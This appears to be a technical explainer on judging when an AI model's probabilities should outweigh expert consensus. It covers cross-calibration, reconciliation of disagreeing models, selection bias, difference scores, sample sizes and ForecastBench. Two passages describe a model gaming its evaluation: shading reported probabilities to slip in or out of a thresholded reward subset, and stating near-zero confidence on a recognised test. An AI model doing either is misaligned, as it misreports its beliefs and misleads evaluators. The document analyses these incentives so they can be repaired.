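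In their example, two forecasters predict whether unemployment will rise. If one keeps saying 40% when the other says 30%, the frequency on those occasions can't match both numbers, so at least one forecaster will fail this test. The model in the opening example passes an ordinary calibration test at 80% but fails this one, because the frequencies are 85% and 35% when the cases are split by the experts' views.

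An informed forecaster, who knows the true probability at each step, passes the test with probability 1, even if the other forecasters choose their announcements to spoil it. Their announcements carry no information about the next outcome beyond the true probability, so sorting by them leaves the informed forecaster calibrated.

A forecaster who knows nothing can pass an ordinary calibration test by hedging, but bluffing is much harder when calibration is checked separately for each prediction an informed forecaster makes. If it rains on half of all days, a bluffer who always says 50% looks perfectly calibrated overall. But when an informed forecaster correctly says 80% on some days and 20% on others, the bluffer fails on both groups of days, because it rains on 80% of the first and 20% of the second.

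A bluffer can pass alongside an informed forecaster only by announcing the same range as the forecaster, or a neighboring one, at all but finitely many steps. Feinberg and Stewart prove that any bluffing strategy, even a randomized one, fails with probability 1 for all but a "category one" set of true processes, which is small in a technical sense. The exceptions are roughly the processes whose probabilities the strategy happens to track.

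Even if nobody is informed, a stricter version of the test with non-overlapping ranges stops two bluffers from both passing, apart from a similarly small set of exceptions. But this version can fail an informed forecaster whose probabilities get closer and closer to the edge of a range.

The guarantees don't hold for bluffers who coordinate their random choices, because they can act as one forecaster and pass together. Two models with similar training might come close to this without deliberate coordination. No fixed number of steps is enough to expose every bluffer. The forecasters must also announce at the same time, because otherwise a model could pass by reading an informed expert's forecast and copying it.

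Feinberg and Stewart compare their test with one by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, which multiplies the probabilities each forecaster gave to what happened and picks the forecaster with the larger product. This is the same as picking the forecaster with the lower total log score. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test limits how many steps a bluffer's forecasts can be far from the truth, whatever the bluffer's strategy, but it can't detect when every forecaster is bluffing.

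Strähl and Ziegel (2017), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, connect cross-calibration to scoring rules. If a model is cross-calibrated with respect to itself and the experts, its expected score is better than theirs on every strictly proper rule, unless the model and the experts always give the same probability. On the Brier score, its expected lead equals the average squared gap between their probabilities. A cross-calibrated model that says 80% where experts say 20% should lead by 0.36 on average on those claims. A much smaller lead over many such claims would be evidence that the model is overconfident on them.

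Strähl and Ziegel suggest checking cross-calibration on real forecasts by sorting them into a few broad bins, because the number of combinations of bins must stay small relative to the number of observations. Three bins for the model and three for the experts make nine combinations.

### Multicalibration

Cross-calibration groups claims by what the forecasters say. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and others introduced in 2018, requires calibration within each of many specified groups at once, and the groups may overlap. An analyst might list claims about cancer drugs, claims about small companies and claims that specialists reject. To build a multicalibrated model, a developer looks for a listed group in which the average stated probability differs from how often the claims are true, adjusts the model's probabilities for that group, and repeats. According to *Reconciling Individual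 Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023), the data needed grow only modestly with the number of groups.

Multicalibration guarantees calibration only for the groups on the list. If the developer never recorded the experts' views, the list cannot include "claims that experts reject", and a multicalibrated model could still be 45 points too confident on those claims.

Two models can both be multicalibrated across a long list of groups and still give very different probabilities for the same claim. But the claims on which they disagree form a new group, and an analyst can check whether each model is calibrated on it.

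### Reconciling two models that disagree

Roth and colleagues show that if two models disagree substantially on many claims, data on outcomes must falsify at least one of them. They say that the models disagree on a claim if their probabilities differ by more than a chosen gap ε. Let α be the share of claims on which this happens. The proof takes three steps:

1. Divide the disagreements into those where the first model's probability is higher and those where the second's is higher. At least one of these groups contains a share α/2 of all claims.
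2. In that group the two models' average probabilities differ by at least ε.
3. The frequency of true claims in the group cannot be close to both averages, so it is at least ε/2 away from one of them.

The disagreements must be split by direction. If the first model were 40 points higher on half of them and 40 points lower on the other half, the two overall averages could be identical, and comparing them with the frequency would not reveal either model's errors.

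The analyst can also use the group to repair the falsified model. Let Δ be the frequency of true claims in the group minus the model's average probability there. Adding Δ to each of the model's probabilities in the group lowers its Brier score by exactly Δ² times the group's share of all claims. The analyst then compares the models again and repeats the step until the models disagree on less than a share α of claims.

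This settles the dispute in the opening example in two updates. Let each claim be that the model's answer is right, and suppose the experts give it a probability of 80% when they agree with the model and 20% when they disagree. The model is right on 35% of the 100 contested claims, so its 80% is 45 points too high and the experts' 20% is 15 points too low. Lowering the model's probability to 35% on these claims improves its overall Brier score by 0.1 × 0.45² = 0.02025, from 0.160 to about 0.140. If ε is ten points, the remaining 15-point gap still counts as a disagreement, so the second update raises the experts' 20% to 35%, which improves their score too.

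The process always ends, because every update lowers one party's Brier score by at least αε²/16 and no Brier score can fall below zero. The number of updates is therefore at most 16/(αε²) times the sum of the two initial Brier scores. In the example, this worst-case bound is almost 5,000 updates.

With a finite sample, the updates must use fresh outcomes that played no part in building either model. The process needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/(α³ε²) claims, ignoring some logarithmic factors, to leave disagreements on at most a share 2α of claims with probability 1 − δ. Estimating the frequency in one group that contains a share α of the claims takes about ln(1/δ)/(αε²). With α at 5%, ε at ten points and δ at 5%, the first task needs roughly 2.4 million claims and the second roughly 6,000, of which only about 300 would belong to the group. Neither figure depends on how complex the models are.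 Both are only order-of-magnitude estimates, but they suggest that the planner needs far fewer claims to learn how often the model is right on one kind of disagreement than to reconcile the model with the specialists everywhere.

The method can be extended to let outsiders challenge a model. In what Roth and colleagues call a "contestable" model, anyone can name a group of claims, and the challenge succeeds if the group is large and the model's average probability for those claims is far from the fraction that are true. Specialists could name the claims on which they disagree with the model.

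Reconciliation guarantees that the models will agree, but not that they will be right. Roth and colleagues imagine two worlds, one in which every day has a 50% chance of rain and one in which God decided at the beginning of time which half of the days would be rainy. Someone who saw only the dates and the weather couldn't tell which world they were in, so two forecasters who both say 50% would have nothing to reconcile, even if a better forecast were possible in principle. Each update brings a model closer to the true probabilities on average, but the updates stop as soon as the models agree.

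The philosopher Konstantin Genin raised an objection that applies to the planner. If two reconciled models agree about 99% of people, that doesn't help Kasey, who is among the other 1%. Roth and colleagues reply that such cases are rare enough for people to give them more time and attention, for instance by convening a panel of experts. This is a reasonable answer when both forecasts come from machines, but it doesn't work for the planner, because the experts are already one side of her disagreement.

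### Disagreements between language models

Experiments with language models show how a good average can hide weak performance on disagreements. Wang and colleagues studied checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. For each pair, they collected a "contrast set" of questions that only one checkpoint answered correctly, then tested whether a measure of confidence was higher for the right answer.

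One measure was self-consistency, which uses the probability that the model generates its chosen answer or an equivalent one. The comparison was an "oracle", a small addition to the model that the team trained on graded answers from the very checkpoints under test. The table gives each method's AUROC on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*:

| Model | Self-consistency, all questions | Oracle, all questions | Self-consistency, contrast set | Oracle, contrast set |
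|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 8B | 0.886 | 0.890 | 0.760 | 0.825 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.873 | 0.888 | 0.741 | 0.855 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.754 | 0.840 |

For Marin 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, self-consistency almost matched the oracle across the full set of questions but fell well behind it on the contrast set. The contrast-set gap was smaller on another set of questions, TriviaQA, where self-consistency scored 0.823 and the oracle scored 0.840. Since exactly one answer in each pair was right, the team adjusted the confidences with the formula for independent errors before calculating the contrast-set scores.

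A control test explains much of the pattern. It reused an earlier checkpoint's confidence in its own answers as the confidence score for later checkpoints' answers. This method uses no information about the later checkpoints or their answers, yet it achieved an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on all TriviaQA questions, because the checkpoints tend to get the same questions right. On the contrast set it scored exactly 0.5, chance level, because it gives both answers to a question the same confidence.

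These disagreements are between versions of one model, not between a model and human experts. A later checkpoint inherits most of what an earlier one learned, while specialists may have evidence that no version has seen. Building the contrast set also requires knowing which answers were right, but the planner has to recognize a disagreement before knowing the outcome. The results show that a method can look almost ideal on average and still be much worse on disagreements, but not how large the drop would be against specialists.

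Separately trained models show a similar drop. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, some using that model's internal activations as it read the question and others using the activations of other models. Their main tests covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Over all questions, another model's activations usually predicted whether a model answered correctly about as well as the model's own. Ashuach and colleagues attribute this to how often two models were both right or both wrong, which was on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. Prediction was much harder on questions that only one of them got right. For Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA, the reported differences imply that the AUROC fell from about 0.75 to 0.53 with the model's own activations,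 and from about 0.73 to 0.50 with those of the best other model.

The model's own activations kept a small advantage on factual disagreements but had none in mathematics. Much of the ability to predict right answers on average seems to come from how hard the question is. Difficulty is the same for both parties, so it is little help in deciding which of them to believe when they disagree.

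## How to score the claims on which model and experts disagree

A test on contested claims depends first on how the analyst chooses them. Any contrarian will beat the experts if the analyst chooses only cases in which the expert consensus proved wrong, even though those are the cases where a better source would have helped.

Suppose specialists give each of 1,000 drug trials a 20% chance of success, and 200 succeed. A model that answers 99% every time, whatever the evidence, has a Brier score of 0.78 over all the trials, far worse than the specialists' 0.16. On the 200 successes alone, the model scores 0.0001 and the specialists score 0.64.

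### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem with disasters. If people judge forecasters only after a catastrophe, forecasters benefit from always predicting one. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press attributed superior skill to economists who had predicted it. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter over the L'Aquila earthquake, after prosecutors accused them of failing to warn the public. The Supreme Court acquitted them three years later.

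The proof, which Lerch and colleagues take from work by Gneiting and Ranjan in 2011, shows that a proper score stops being proper when the analyst multiplies it by a weight that depends on the outcome. For a yes/no claim it takes a few lines. Let the weight be *w*₁ if the claim is true and *w*₀ if it is false, and let S(*p*, 1) and S(*p*, 0) be the scores for stating *p* in each case. A forecaster who believes *q* expects

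*q* *w*₁ S(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) *w*₀ S(*p*, 0)

Dividing this by *q* *w*₁ + (1 − *q*) *w*₀, which does not depend on *p*, gives the ordinary expected score of someone who believes

*q*\* = *q* *w*₁ / (*q* *w*₁ + (1 − *q*) *w*₀)

Since S is proper, a forecaster scores best by stating *q*\*, which equals *q* only if the weights are equal or the forecaster is certain. Leaving out every false claim sets *w*₀ to zero, so *q*\* is 100% whatever the forecaster believes. Choosing "cases where the consensus proved wrong" keeps only the true claims among those the experts doubted and only the false ones among those they favored, so a forecaster scores best by contradicting the experts with complete certainty every time.

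Milder selection does less damage. If surprising successes are five times as likely as failures to enter the record, a forecaster who believes 20% gets the best expected score by stating 56%.

Lerch and colleagues also simulated forecasts of a quantity that follows a bell curve. One forecaster knew the correct curve for each case, while an "extremist" always shifted it upwards by the same large amount. Over all cases, the informed forecaster had a log score of 1.22 and the extremist 5.90, where lower is better. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, scoring 1.88 against the informed forecaster's 2.30. This reversal disappeared when outcomes were highly predictable, so the risk of it is greatest in fields where even good forecasters are often surprised.

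For quantities, statisticians have developed proper scores that emphasize extreme outcomes. The censored likelihood score, for example, applies the full log score when the outcome falls in the region of interest, and otherwise scores only the total probability the forecaster put on that region. In simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that it had no clear advantage over the plain log score in detecting the better forecast. Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, reply that those simulations left out the case where weighting helps, when a forecast is good inside the region and poor outside it. The dispute hardly matters for yes/no claims, because if the region of interest is "the claim is true", the censored score equals the ordinary log score on every claim, including the false ones.

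### Question sets filtered for model failure

Selecting questions by outcome can also work against a model. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 2,500 expert-written questions in more than a hundred subjects. Contributors first tried each question on several leading language models, and the organizers rejected it if the models answered correctly. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 produced questions that the models failed, and these went on to human reviewers.

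At release, eight models got between 2.7% and 13.4% of the questions right, with calibration errors of 73 to 89 percentage points. (This version of calibration error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than in the ECE.)

Selecting claims that models get wrong would produce figures like these even for a calibrated model. If a test kept only the 200 claims that the calibrated model in the previous section got wrong at 80% confidence, the model's accuracy would be zero and its calibration error would be 80 points. The effect on the real test was weaker because models' answers vary between runs and some of the models tested were not used in the filtering.

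Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low accuracy is partly by design, but they read the calibration errors as a sign of hallucination. They have a point, since a good forecaster should notice that a question is unusually hard and state a lower confidence. But the filter also removed hard questions that the models happened to get right, and nobody could tell this from the remaining questions. A low calibration error on such a test would be ambiguous too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model could get every answer wrong and have no calibration error if it stated 0% confidence each time. A model that recognized the test could come close by stating very low confidence on every question.

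Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, the top model answers 54.8% of the questions correctly and has a calibration error of 39 points. The next two have nearly the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51 points. The filter targeted an earlier generation of models, so it probably affected these two similarly, and the difference between their calibration errors is better evidence about calibration than either error alone. Some of the improvement since the benchmark's release may be due to the filter's age, because newer models share fewer of the older models' mistakes.

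A filter that keeps only the questions models fail also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of those passed the filter, they would have made up 16% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. The reviewers evidently missed many faulty keys. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions chosen for close study had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Many of Gemini 3 Pro's apparent errors on the faulty items in *HLE-Verified* (2026) were also errors in the test, since revising those items raised the model's accuracy on them from 19% to 49% and cut its calibration error from 74 to 45 points.

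### Choosing by the stated gap

The safe way to select claims is by their forecasts, for instance by taking every claim on which the model and the experts differ by at least 20 points. Lerch and colleagues note that this avoids the problems caused by selecting on outcomes. If claims come true with probability *p* whenever the model's forecast is *p* and the experts' is *e*, then the model is calibrated on any set of claims selected using only *p* and *e*. If the model is overconfident where the gaps are large, that is a fault in the model rather than an effect of the selection, and the hospital planner will encounter it too, because she sees the gap before the outcome.

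But a subset that is sound for analysis can be a bad basis for rewards, because the model's own forecast affects which claims are included. Suppose a developer rewards a model for its average difference score, the experts' Brier score minus the model's, on claims where their forecasts differ by at least 20 points. The model's average so far is 0.10, and on the next claim the experts say 20% while the model believes 45%. If the model reports 45%, it can expect to score about 0.06, which would lower its average. If it reports 39% instead, the gap is only 19 points, so the claim is excluded and the average stays at 0.10.

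Rewarding the total score instead of the average creates the opposite incentive, which is to exaggerate disagreement. If the experts say 20% and the model's actual estimate is 35%, reporting 35% leaves the claim outside the subset and earns nothing. Reporting 40% brings the claim in and earns an expected 0.02.

### Difference scores over all claims

The repair is to sum the difference scores over all claims, with no threshold. For a claim with outcome *y*, the Brier difference is

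*D* = (*e* − *y*)² − (*p* − *y*)²

When the two probabilities are equal, *D* is exactly zero, so agreements drop out without anyone having to remove them. The experts' term does not depend on what the model states, so the model still does best by reporting what it believes. (This fails if the experts read the model's forecast before settling on their own, since the model could then profit by misleading them.)

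Let *q* be the claim's true chance. By the algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper, each party's expected score is its squared distance from *q* plus *q*(1 − *q*). The last part cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

Expected *D* = (*e* − *q*)² − (*p* − *q*)²

The expected gain is (*p* − *e*)² if the model's probability is right (*q* = *p*), −(*p* − *e*)² if the experts' probability is right (*q* = *e*), and zero if *q* is halfway between *p* and *e*. In the planner's case, with the model at 80% and the specialists at 20%, the model gains 0.60 if the trial succeeds and loses 0.60 if it fails. Over many such claims, its average gain would be +0.36 if 80% of them came true, −0.36 if 20% did, and zero if half did.

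Because the gaps are squared, large ones count for much more than small ones. If the model is right about all of a hundred claims with five-point gaps, together they can add at most 0.25 to the expected total, less than a single claim with a 60-point gap can add. An analyst should therefore check whether a few claims produced the result.

The difference in log scores works the same way, except that the break-even point is usually not the midpoint. If the model assigns a claim a 99% probability and the experts assign it 80%, the model has the better expected Brier score when the true chance is above 89.5%, but the better expected log score only when it is above 93.4%.

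The economist Robin Hanson built a betting mechanism on the same subtraction. In his market scoring rule, anyone may replace the current probability of a claim with their own. Once the outcome is known, they receive the previous probability's penalty minus their own, or pay the difference if their own is larger. Under the Brier version, a model that moves the specialists' 20% to 80% would earn 0.60 if the claim is true and lose 0.60 if it is false, while a model that leaves it at 20% would earn nothing. The intermediate penalties cancel when the payments are summed, so the sponsor owes only the first probability's penalty minus the last one's. If the market opens at 50%, the sponsor owes at most 0.25 per claim, however many people trade.

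### Why difference scores cannot rank models

A difference score shows whether a model beats the experts. It might also seem to show which of several models contributes most beyond them, but it does not. If every model answers the same claims and the experts' forecasts are fixed, then

Model's average *D* = experts' average Brier score − model's average Brier score

The experts' average is the same for every model, so subtracting a model's Brier score from it only reverses the direction of the scale. Ranking models by the difference score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by raw Brier score. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by Vaticinus Research, a developer of forecasting systems, makes this point about leaderboards that compare models with betting markets.

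When models answer different claims, the two rankings can differ, but only because some models were given claims on which the experts scored badly. The usual remedy is to estimate each claim's difficulty from everyone's scores and adjust for it. Since the experts' score is a fixed number for each claim, this adjustment also removes its effect, and the two rankings match again.

Ranking models by the average difference in Brier score (the specialists' score minus the model's) can favor a model that only copies the specialists. Suppose half of a set of claims are true, and specialists state 80% or 20% on each and are calibrated, which gives them a Brier score of 0.16. Model A copies them, so its average difference is zero. Model B states 70% or 30%, is also calibrated, and makes its errors independently of theirs. Its Brier score is 0.21, so its average difference is −0.05 and it ranks below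 model A, although model A contributes nothing.

### Whether the model adds anything to the experts

Combining model B's forecasts with the specialists' improves on the specialists' forecasts alone. The two favor the same answer on 62% of claims, and that answer is right 90% of the time. When they favor different answers, the specialists are right 63% of the time. Using these percentages as confidence levels would give a Brier score of 0.143, better than the specialists' 0.16. When model B disagrees, a planner should therefore still side with the specialists, but with 63% confidence instead of 80%.

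An encompassing regression tests for this kind of contribution. The analyst fits the formula

log-odds that the claim is true = *a* + *b* × (experts' log-odds) + *c* × (model's log-odds)

to claims with known outcomes. If *c* is zero, the model's probability adds nothing to the experts'. In the example, *a* is 0 and both *b* and *c* are 1. Full deference to a model requires *a* and *b* to be 0 and *c* to be 1, which means that the model's probability needs no correction and the experts' view adds nothing to it. This is the condition from the previous section, that claims come true with probability *p* whatever the experts say.

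The coefficients are hard to estimate when the two sets of forecasts are similar, because the regression cannot separate their effects. Vaticinus Research found that rankings of models by *c* on random halves of the questions had an average correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score. The incremental log-likelihood is a steadier measure for large pools of forecasts. The analyst fits the formula once with the experts' forecasts alone and once with both sets, then records how much the average log score improves. The improvement is 0.053 for model B and zero for model A.

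Even a useless model seems to improve the fit slightly, because the regression also fits chance patterns in the data. With *N* claims, this false gain averages about 1/(2*N*), or 0.005 for 100 claims. The analyst can subtract this amount, or fit the formula on half of the claims and measure the gain on the rest.

Neither version of the test penalizes overconfidence, since the regression corrects the model's probabilities before using them. A model that gave 99% wherever model B gives 70%, and 1% wherever model B gives 30%, would show the same gain of 0.053, but anyone who relied on its stated probabilities would do very badly. The test should therefore supplement the difference score rather than replace it.

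### How many disagreements are enough

An analyst needs more claims to detect a real advantage when the gap between the model's and experts' probabilities is small. Suppose the model assigns a claim probability *p*, the experts assign it *e*, and the model's probability is correct. The difference score then has a mean of (*p* − *e*)² and a standard deviation of 2|*p* − *e*|√(*p*(1 − *p*)). The standard error of the average score over *n* independent claims is that standard deviation divided by √*n*.

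A one-sided test with a 5% error rate declares the model better when its average is at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. For an 80% chance of passing, the expected average must lie another 0.842 standard errors above that line. Setting the mean equal to 2.487 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 6.18 × 4*p*(1 − *p*) / (*p* − *e*)²

| Model | Experts | Expected gain per claim | Claims needed |
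|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.36 | 11 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.16 | 33 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.04 | 149 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.01 | 223 |
| 55% | 45% | 0.01 | about 610 |

The smallest figures are rough because the formula assumes that the average follows a bell curve. The figures are also correct only if the model's probabilities are exactly right. If the model says 70%, the experts say 30% and 60% of the claims come true, the analyst needs 149 claims instead of 33. These figures count only disagreements, so if one claim in 20 is a 70–30 disagreement, the analyst needs about 660 resolved claims to get 33 of them.

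Related claims carry less information than independent ones. Five trials of similar drugs may succeed or fail together, which makes them closer to one test of the model than to five. If claims come in groups of *m* and the score differences within a group have a correlation of *r*, the required number of claims grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the 33 claims become 99. Forecasts made at regular intervals can also overlap. For example, monthly forecasts of events three months ahead share much of the same news. The Diebold-Mariano test, a standard comparison of two forecasters, divides the average score difference by a standard error that accounts for this overlap.

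Testing many models raises the chance of a false finding. If 20 models are all exactly as good as the experts and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes at the 5% level is 64%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 20, which raises the number of claims needed for a 70–30 disagreement from 33 to 70. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the models declared better. The same problem arises when an analyst tries several topics or definitions of disagreement and reports the best one.

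Checking the result after every new outcome is a form of multiple testing. An analyst who stops as soon as an ordinary test reaches significance will often be stopping on a chance result. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) solves this with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true average difference at its time. The analyst can therefore check the result at any time and stop for any reason.

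The method is based on a bet against a sceptic who claims that the model wins at most half of its 70–30 disagreements with the experts. The gambler starts with $1 and multiplies the money by 1.4 each time the model wins and by 0.6 each time it loses. If the sceptic is right, the gambler's wealth cannot grow on average, and by Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence against the sceptic, whenever it happens. If the model in fact wins 70% of the time, this takes around 40 claims on average, not many more than the 33 needed for a single test at a fixed time.

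Choe and Ramdas use more flexible bets that work for varying gaps, and they test whether one forecaster is better on average, not on every occasion. Their main results need no assumptions about how the outcomes or forecasts arise, but they require scores with a fixed range, which rules out the log score. They also extend the method to subsets chosen before each outcome is known, which would include the claims on which model and experts disagree.

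### Answer keys made from expert votes

All of this assumes an answer key that does not depend on the experts being tested. Many datasets instead use the answer most human judges chose as the key. This makes the consensus right by definition, as the keys in tests of factual recall do, so no amount of data can show that a model was right to disagree.

Even if experts are rarely wrong, scoring a model against their answer key can greatly understate its accuracy on the claims where they disagree. Suppose experts wrote the key for 1,000 yes/no claims and got 20 wrong, and a model disagrees with the key on 50 claims, including all 20. The model is right on 40% of the disputed claims but is marked wrong on all of them. Its overall score is 95% instead of 97%, so nobody looking at the total would notice.

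Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) show in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that scoring against the majority answer also distorts measures of calibration. They used a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, for sentence pairs that had divided earlier judges. They imagined an "oracle" that gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the votes, so an answer chosen by 60 people gets 60%. The oracle's top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is much lower. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier. To score as perfectly calibrated, the oracle would have to give the majority answer 100% even when people are divided.

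Baan and colleagues propose comparing a model's probabilities with the full distribution of votes. This makes sense when human judgement is all there is to predict, as with the meaning of an ambiguous sentence. For a factual claim, though, the comparison measures how well the model predicts the experts' opinions, so a model more accurate than the experts would still be penalized for disagreeing with them.

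The best answer key for factual disagreements is a later event that neither side controls, such as an election or a laboratory test. In medicine, however, outcomes are often missing for exactly the patients on whom the two sides disagreed. In mathematics, a computer-checked proof can settle a dispute. Where no such check exists, a fresh panel can examine the contested claims, provided its members have evidence that the first experts lacked and do not know which answer came from the model. The panel should also examine a random sample of the agreements, because both sides may have made the same mistake.

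### A reporting protocol

An analyst who wants to show whether a model deserves deference over experts could proceed as follows:

1. Before any outcome is known, fix the list of claims, the gap that counts as a disagreement, the scores and the main test. Do not select claims by whether the model or the experts are likely to fail on them.
2. Write down how each claim will resolve, using a source independent of both parties, and what will happen to claims that never resolve.
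3. Record the model's and the experts' probabilities for every claim at the same moment, including the claims on which they agree. Note whether the model had seen the experts' forecast, or they had seen the model's.
4. Once the outcomes are in, report the average Brier and log difference scores over all claims, with error margins that allow for related claims. State how much of the total comes from the few largest gaps.
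5. For the disagreement set, report the number of claims, how often each side was right, and how the average stated probabilities compare with the share that came true. Do this separately for claims on which the model was higher and claims on which it was lower, since errors in opposite directions can cancel.
6. Report whether adding the model's probability to the experts' improves prediction, after correcting for the gain that chance alone would produce.
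7. Say how many models, topics and definitions of disagreement the analysis tried, and correct for that number. If anyone checked the results along the way, use a method that remains valid under continuous monitoring.
8. Publish the forecasts and outcomes claim by claim, and list the unresolved claims with both parties' probabilities, so that others can see whether the missing outcomes are concentrated among the disagreements.

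## Evidence from forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments naturally meet most of these requirements. The outcome is unknown when the forecast is made, so expert opinion cannot serve as the answer key, and the answer cannot be in a model's training data. A market or crowd probability for the same event is usually available for comparison. Organizers can also collect hundreds of outcomes within months, whereas a drug trial may take years to finish.

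### A market price as the expert consensus

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents suggests a 20% chance. Such prices have a good record. According to *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), the Iowa Electronic Markets' election-eve forecasts missed by 1.33 percentage points on average, and these markets were also more accurate than polls more than 100 days before the vote.

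However, a market price only narrows the traders' average belief to a range, according to a 2006 result by Charles Manski that the same paper cites. Suppose every trader has the same budget and spends all of it on whichever side looks underpriced. At a price of 20 cents, each contract takes 20 cents from a "yes" buyer and 80 cents from a "no" buyer, so a fifth of the money, and hence a fifth of the traders, is on the "yes" side. Those traders could believe the probability is anything from 20% to 100%, and the others anything from 0% to 20%, so the average belief could be anywhere from 4% to 36%.

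Traders are not necessarily specialists, and Vaticinus Research notes that prices have known biases, especially for favorites and long shots. These problems matter less when the price is used as a benchmark for a model to beat, because a benchmark needs to be accurate rather than representative. But a model that loses to a heavily traded market on interest rates would not necessarily lose to specialists in a field where few people bet.

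### ForecastBench and the parity finding

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the best-known comparison of AI systems with skilled human forecasters. The humans are superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

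Each round has 500 yes/no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from templates and data series such as stock prices, economic indicators and Wikipedia statistics. The other half are "market questions" from four forecasting platforms. Each comes with the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, or with the crowd forecast from that day if the question is from Metaculus, which has no trading. Entrants in the main tournament may also use web search, extra training and combinations of models.

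The superforecasters answered in July 2024 and the newest AI systems in 2026, so the benchmark has to compare scores on different questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out from the published code how it does this for market questions:

1. Subtract the Brier score of the market price on the due date from the forecaster's Brier score, and average over the forecaster's questions. A negative result means that the forecaster beat the market.
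2. Add the market's average Brier score over all the questions in the pool, which was 0.0769 in August 2026.
3. Take the square root, subtract it from 1 and multiply by 100.

The result is the Brier Index, on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. The superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173, which gives them an index of 75.6 on market questions.

This adjustment assumes that a given lead over the market means the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus found that forecasters generally do better relative to the market on questions that are hard for the market, but that correcting for this would raise the superforecasters' lead only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. The adjustment also assumes that the markets of 2024 and 2026 are equally hard to beat. If markets have improved since 2024, the superforecasters' lead would be smaller today.

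The top AI system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute tested each leading system against the hypothesis that it was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system from a named entrant to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above that median.

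These p-values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they do not establish it either. The superforecasters' market score rests on only 57 resolved questions. Its 95% interval runs from a lead of 0.0016 over the market to a lead of 0.0354, or from about 73 to 80 on the Brier Index. An AI system could be several points better or worse than the superforecasters and still show no statistically significant difference. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

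### The dispute over the human baseline

The same month, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute had compared improving machines with two-year-old forecasts from people who worked largely alone and hardly updated them. Teams of superforecasters do better than individuals. The company's earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, adds that about eight people forecast each question, whereas even a basic commission from the company uses 16 or more. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the answer, but its point is sound, because the benchmark's conditions probably made superforecasters less accurate than a client could expect.

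In that earlier post, from April 2026, the company reported that superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. As Dominus explains, the superforecasters' index fell because the average in step 2 rose by 37%, while their forecasts and their lead over the market stayed the same. That rise cannot explain why Cassi moved ahead, because the same average enters everyone's index on any given day. The index values imply that the best AI system in April was about 0.002 worse than the market and that Cassi's later system was 0.022 better.

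Good Judgment also questions whether the market questions test judgement about unusual events. The institute's examples include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which looks much like a dataset question. Another complaint is that models may copy the prices they see. The institute had earlier reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and that the model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

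As outside evidence, Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but relied heavily on market-based trackers. The company says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they were certain of a rate cut when the market put the probability in the low 90s. They were right, but moving from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score on one question by only 0.0064, so it would take many such decisions to show a reliable advantage.

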